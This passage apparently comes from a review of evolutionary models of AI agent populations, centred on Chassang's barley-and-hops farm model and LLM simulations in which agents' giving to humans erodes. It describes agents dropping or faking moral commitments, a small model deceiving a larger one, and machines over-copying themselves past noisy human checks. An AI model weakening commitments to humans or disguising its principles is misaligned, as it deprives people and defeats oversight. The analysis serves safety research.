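Those results for hidden preferences assume that agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, drop this assumption. Their index of assortativity, σ, is the chance that a rare mutant meets another of its kind, which is zero when meetings are random. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the preferences that resist invasion are those of *homo moralis* (the type that Lu and colleagues trained into GPT-4o) with a weight κ on morality equal to σ. Pure self-interest is stable only if σ is zero or if an agent's payoff does not depend on what others do.

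In the donation game, homo moralis gains κb − c from each additional act of cooperation, so it cooperates if κ is above c/b. If selection sets κ equal to σ, cooperation survives only when σ is above c/b, the same condition as for the one-shot game in the section on population cycles. With b = 2 and c = 1, Lu and colleagues' moral agent, which has κ = 0.5, would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

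In other prisoner's dilemmas, there is a middle range of κ where homo moralis cooperates some of the time. In Alger and Weibull's example, both players get 5 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. The middle range in this game is between 1/4 and 2/3. Homo moralis never cooperates if κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperates if κ is 2/3 or more.

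### Giving that brings nothing back

In every game so far, cooperation benefits another agent in the population. Developers may also want agents to make sacrifices for people who cannot reward them with more copies. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether a population of agents would keep making these sacrifices if no human controlled which agents multiplied.

The agents run farms. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and in each period every barley farm meets a random hops farm. Both get beer if both agree to trade, and otherwise neither does. Each farm then decides what share of its beer to give to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die in every period, and the survivors win the vacant places in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits the winner's principles. Farms can see each other's principles before they trade.

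From here on, s is the share of its beer that an aligned farm gives away, and each successful trade yields one unit of beer. A farm that gives away half invests 0.5 per trade, and a selfish farm invests 1.

This makes cooperation harder to sustain than in the donation game, where assortment and reciprocity work because cooperators do well with one another. Two aligned farms expand more slowly than two selfish ones, so aligned farms would lose even if they met only each other. Reciprocity does not help either, because the humans give nothing in return.

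The same difference weakens a well-known explanation of human punishment. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment*, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003) modelled people who punish defectors even though doing so leaves them worse off. Punishers lose little once defectors are rare, since there is hardly anyone left to punish, and groups with many punishers cooperate more and so do better than other groups. Competition between groups can therefore maintain punishment. As Chassang points out, a group of farms that enforces giving to humans does worse than a selfish group, so competition between groups would work against that enforcement.

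### Chains of enforcement unravel from the top

Farms can still protect giving by refusing to trade. In the mathematical model, a farm's type specifies which rules it has. The basic rule is to give s to humans. A first-order enforcer also refuses to trade with partners that lack the basic rule, a second-order enforcer refuses those that lack the first-order rule, and so on up to some finite level.

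According to Proposition 1, no population that gives to humans is evolutionarily stable if its rules stop at a finite level. No farm checks whether its partners have the highest rule in use, so a mutant that drops this rule loses no trades and may gain some by accepting partners it would have refused. Once the highest rule is gone, no farm checks for the next one down, so mutants can drop that rule without losing trades too.

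In a population of first-order enforcers with s = 0.5, a lenient mutant that gives to humans but trades with anyone invests 0.5, the same as everyone else, so it can spread by drift, as ALLC does among TFT agents. A lone selfish farm can trade only with lenient farms, so its expected investment equals their share of the population. Once that share passes one half, selfish farms grow faster than the others. If a few selfish farms are always present, selection also favours leniency, because enforcers lose the trades they refuse.

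Researchers who study human cooperation use the term *second-order free riders* for those who, like the lenient farms, cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) note in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that, because of these free riders, standard analyses appear to show that punishment alone cannot sustain cooperation.

The second part of the proposition is that a wholly selfish population is stable. This is because a mutant that gives to humans has only 1 − s left to invest, and a mutant that refuses selfish partners has no one to trade with.

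### A rule that protects itself

A *norm enforcer* adds a rule to refuse any partner that does not share all of its rules, including this one. A lenient farm now counts as a violator and cannot trade with the residents. Stern Judging penalises leniency in a similar way when everyone holds the same opinions.

**Proposition 2** says that a population of norm enforcers is evolutionarily stable. If mutants make up a share u of the farms, a norm enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − u) on average, because it trades only with other norm enforcers. A mutant can trade only with other mutants, so it invests at most u. The enforcers grow faster as long as

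$$u < \frac{1-s}{2-s},$$

which is 1/3 when s = 0.5. With 20% selfish mutants, the enforcers invest 0.4 and the mutants 0.2. With 40%, the enforcers invest 0.3 and the mutants 0.4.

The threshold would be one half if the enforcers gave nothing away. Giving shifts it against them, so selfish farms need one third of the population to start winning, while enforcers need two thirds. **Proposition 3** shows what this does when mutants keep arriving. It uses the rare-mutation method from the section on population cycles, with only norm enforcers and selfish farms, and mutations equally likely in both directions. A single mutant takes over a population of N with these probabilities:

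$$\text{selfish: } \left(\frac{1}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}, \qquad \text{enforcer: } \left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}.$$

For ten farms and s = 0.5, a selfish mutant succeeds about once in 38 attempts and an enforcer once in 19,683. The selfish state therefore lasts 512 times as long as the enforcing state, and the population spends 1/513 of its time with norm enforcers. In larger populations, that share shrinks towards zero.

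However, the long run can be extremely long. In a population of 100, a selfish mutant would take over in about four of every 10¹⁸ attempts, so if mutants arrived one at a time, norm enforcers would persist for longer than any real system runs. For a fleet of that size, the proposition matters less than the threshold in Proposition 2, because many simultaneous mutations could push the population past it.

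### Enforcement that waits for a majority

Norm enforcers do badly in the minority because they refuse most trades and give away half of what little they produce. Chassang therefore proposes *pragmatic enforcers*, which adjust both habits to their own share of the population. One version, with s = 0.5, behaves as follows:

| Pragmatic enforcers' share of farms | Partners they accept | Share given to humans |
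|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | anyone | nothing |
| 50% to 85% | only their own kind | nothing |
| 85% to 95% | only their own kind | rises from nothing to 50% |
| Above 95% | only their own kind | 50% |

When they are in the minority, they act exactly like selfish farms, so they spread or shrink by chance. Once they reach half the population, refusing to deal with outsiders hurts the outsiders more than it hurts the farms that refuse. They start giving only when this advantage is large enough to offset what they lose by giving, which requires a population share of at least 1/(2 − s), or two thirds when s = 0.5. They never invest less than selfish farms.

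By Proposition 4, a population with these two types then spends at least half its time with pragmatic enforcers only, whatever its size. This bound is cautious, since the same formulas give 99% with ten farms and the thresholds in the table, compared with 0.2% for norm enforcers. Pragmatic enforcers again lasted far better than the other types in a numerical check with 30 farms, where unconditional givers could also appear. This durability has a drawback for humans, who receive nothing whenever the enforcers are below the giving threshold.

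Researchers who study human punishment had already proposed something similar. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) argue that people often gang up on free riders when it is worthwhile. In earlier models, each person punished regardless of what others did. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had successive groups of ten undergraduates play a public goods game in which punishment worked better the more people joined in. Coordinated punishment developed over the generations, which in one experiment passed on only written advice. Unlike the farms, though, these punishers lived in groups that gained from cooperation.

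### One hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang also simulated the farms with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making every decision. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, a short numbered list of principles in plain English. Chassang tested four starting constitutions, with ten runs for each.

All four told farms to give at least 50% of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. Altruists had no other principles. Enforcers also refused partners that did not commit to giving at least 40%. Norm enforcers did the same, and also refused any partner that did not screen its own partners the same way.

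The pragmatic constitution was milder than the theory. It lowered giving to 30%, instead of zero, when the partner made no commitment to humans. It also told farms the average share of beer that humans had received in the previous round, and to relax their trading rules when that average fell below 40%.

Forty farms died in each round, and new ones inherited the constitutions of the farms that won the places. The model also had a 25% chance per round of rewriting one of a farm's ten possible principles from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. Every farm then revised its whole list to add what it had learned. The constitution was also a farm's only memory of which seeds grew well, so useful facts and moral commitments had to share its limited space.

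| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Giving declined over time under every constitution. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers gave only about 6%. They seldom dropped the commitment outright. More often it weakened, became conditional, or gave way to principles about growth and seeds.

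Norm enforcers also produced 23% less beer than altruists because they refused so many trades, and humans received hardly more from them than from simple enforcers. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans about a quarter more than either of the other two enforcer types, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p about 0.05).

The ranking was the same in ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, where the share given to humans rose from 16.9% for altruists to 34.4% for pragmatic enforcers. The ranking was less consistent in single runs with gpt-5-mini. In one variant, simple enforcers gave humans 4,255 units and norm enforcers gave only 3,792.

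### Other explanations for the decline

The simulation had no control in which farms died and multiplied at random, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues ran for their arithmetic market. Rewriting alone could account for much of the decline. Each principle had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten per round, so only about 8% of lineages would keep their original sharing principle untouched over 100 rounds. A rewritten principle might still mention humans, but the model had no instruction to keep the old commitment.

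The mutation rate was also far outside the range that Proposition 3 covers. In a large-population version of the two-type model, with 40% turnover per round and s = 0.5, norm enforcers collapse if more than about 4.3% of them turn selfish each round. In the simulation, about 7.5% of farms per round had one of a norm enforcer's three principles on giving and trade rewritten. Not every rewrite made a farm selfish, but mutation at this rate could cause the enforcers to collapse without a long run of bad luck.

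Repetition is a second possible explanation for the differences between constitutions. The altruist constitution mentions giving to humans in one principle, the enforcer and norm-enforcer constitutions in two, and the pragmatic one in three. The amount of beer humans received closely follows this count. Repeated mentions are harder to erase by rewriting one principle at a time, and they remind the model of humans more often when it decides how much to give. Researchers could test this with a constitution that repeats the sharing principle in different words but has no trading rules.

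Late in the runs, when farms gave little to humans, many were still refusing trades. Chassang suggests that the habit of refusing lasts longer than the habit of giving. This could be a problem for pragmatic enforcement, because Proposition 4 assumes that selfish farms trade with anyone. If selfish farms instead trade only with each other, pragmatic enforcers in the minority lose the trades that let them keep pace, and the only difference between the two types is that pragmatic enforcers sometimes give beer away. With the thresholds used above, the pragmatic enforcers' long-run share falls from 99% to 43% for ten farms, and to about 0.2% for 100.

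### When farms can hide what they do

The propositions all require farms to read each other's true principles, which Chassang calls the main one of the model's strong assumptions. A company can publish the constitution it gives its AI model, but outsiders cannot easily check that the AI model applies it to every decision, and a full check might expose trade secrets. Partners could respond to each other's past choices instead. A partner's description of itself is not enough, since even the small model in Piche and colleagues' experiment learned to deceive a larger one.

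Suppose a mutant displays the norm enforcers' constitution but gives nothing to humans. If partners detect the fraud with probability d and then refuse to trade, the mutant invests 1 − d on average, while residents, who give a share s to humans, invest 1 − s. Enforcers therefore keep the mutant out only if d is greater than s. For example, farms that give away half their beer must detect more than half of the attempted frauds.

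A less greedy mutant is harder to spot. One that gives 45% instead of 50% invests 0.55 per trade instead of 0.50, so it spreads unless partners refuse more than one in eleven of its trades. Under the simulated constitutions, farms had to give at least 50% but accept partners that committed to 40%, so a farm could cut its giving to 40% and invest a fifth more without losing any trades.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how serious small deviations can be. In its model of a market economy, firms buy machines that can produce consumer goods or copies of themselves. A machine's software fixes how many copies it makes before it turns to consumer goods, while humans decide how much electricity it gets. In an efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one copy, which replaces it. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies would become 100 times as common in about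 463 generations if nothing held it back.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then give such machines less electricity, and an efficient economy can be stable. If the buyers' signal of how many copies a machine makes is even slightly noisy, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines produce only machines and humans consume nothing. As a mutant's deviation gets smaller, it becomes harder for buyers to notice, and the market's penalty shrinks faster than the mutant's advantage in copying itself.

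Refusing to trade could be a stronger deterrent than a lower price, because a refused farm gets no beer. But even small deviations would have to raise the chance of refusal enough to deter them. When s = 0.5, a farm has to lose about 2% of its trades for each percentage point it withholds from humans.

### Losing a principle, and doing without partners

The model also assumes that mutation is equally likely in both directions, which Chassang acknowledges is favourable. There are many more ways to weaken a principle about humans than to rediscover it. In the ten-farm example, if pragmatic enforcers turned selfish 100 times as often as selfish farms turned pragmatic, the enforcers' long-run share would fall from 99% to 49%. An operator could counter this by regularly restoring the original principles, but that would reintroduce the human control that the model leaves out.

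Refusal also works only on agents that need partners. A farm that could grow both barley and hops would lose nothing if others refused to trade with it. Chassang accepts that enforcement fails if production becomes heavily concentrated, but argues that a market with only a few language-model providers could still contain many separate agents. But those agents would share weights, so a single update could raise the share of selfish agents above one third.

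Enforcement among agents might matter less if humans control which agents multiply. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people can use foresight when choosing AI systems and select for traits such as docility, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. It agrees that systems that reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger. But in Ely and Szentes's model, humans choose which machines to buy and how much power to give them, and consumption still falls to zero because buyers cannot see small differences between machines.
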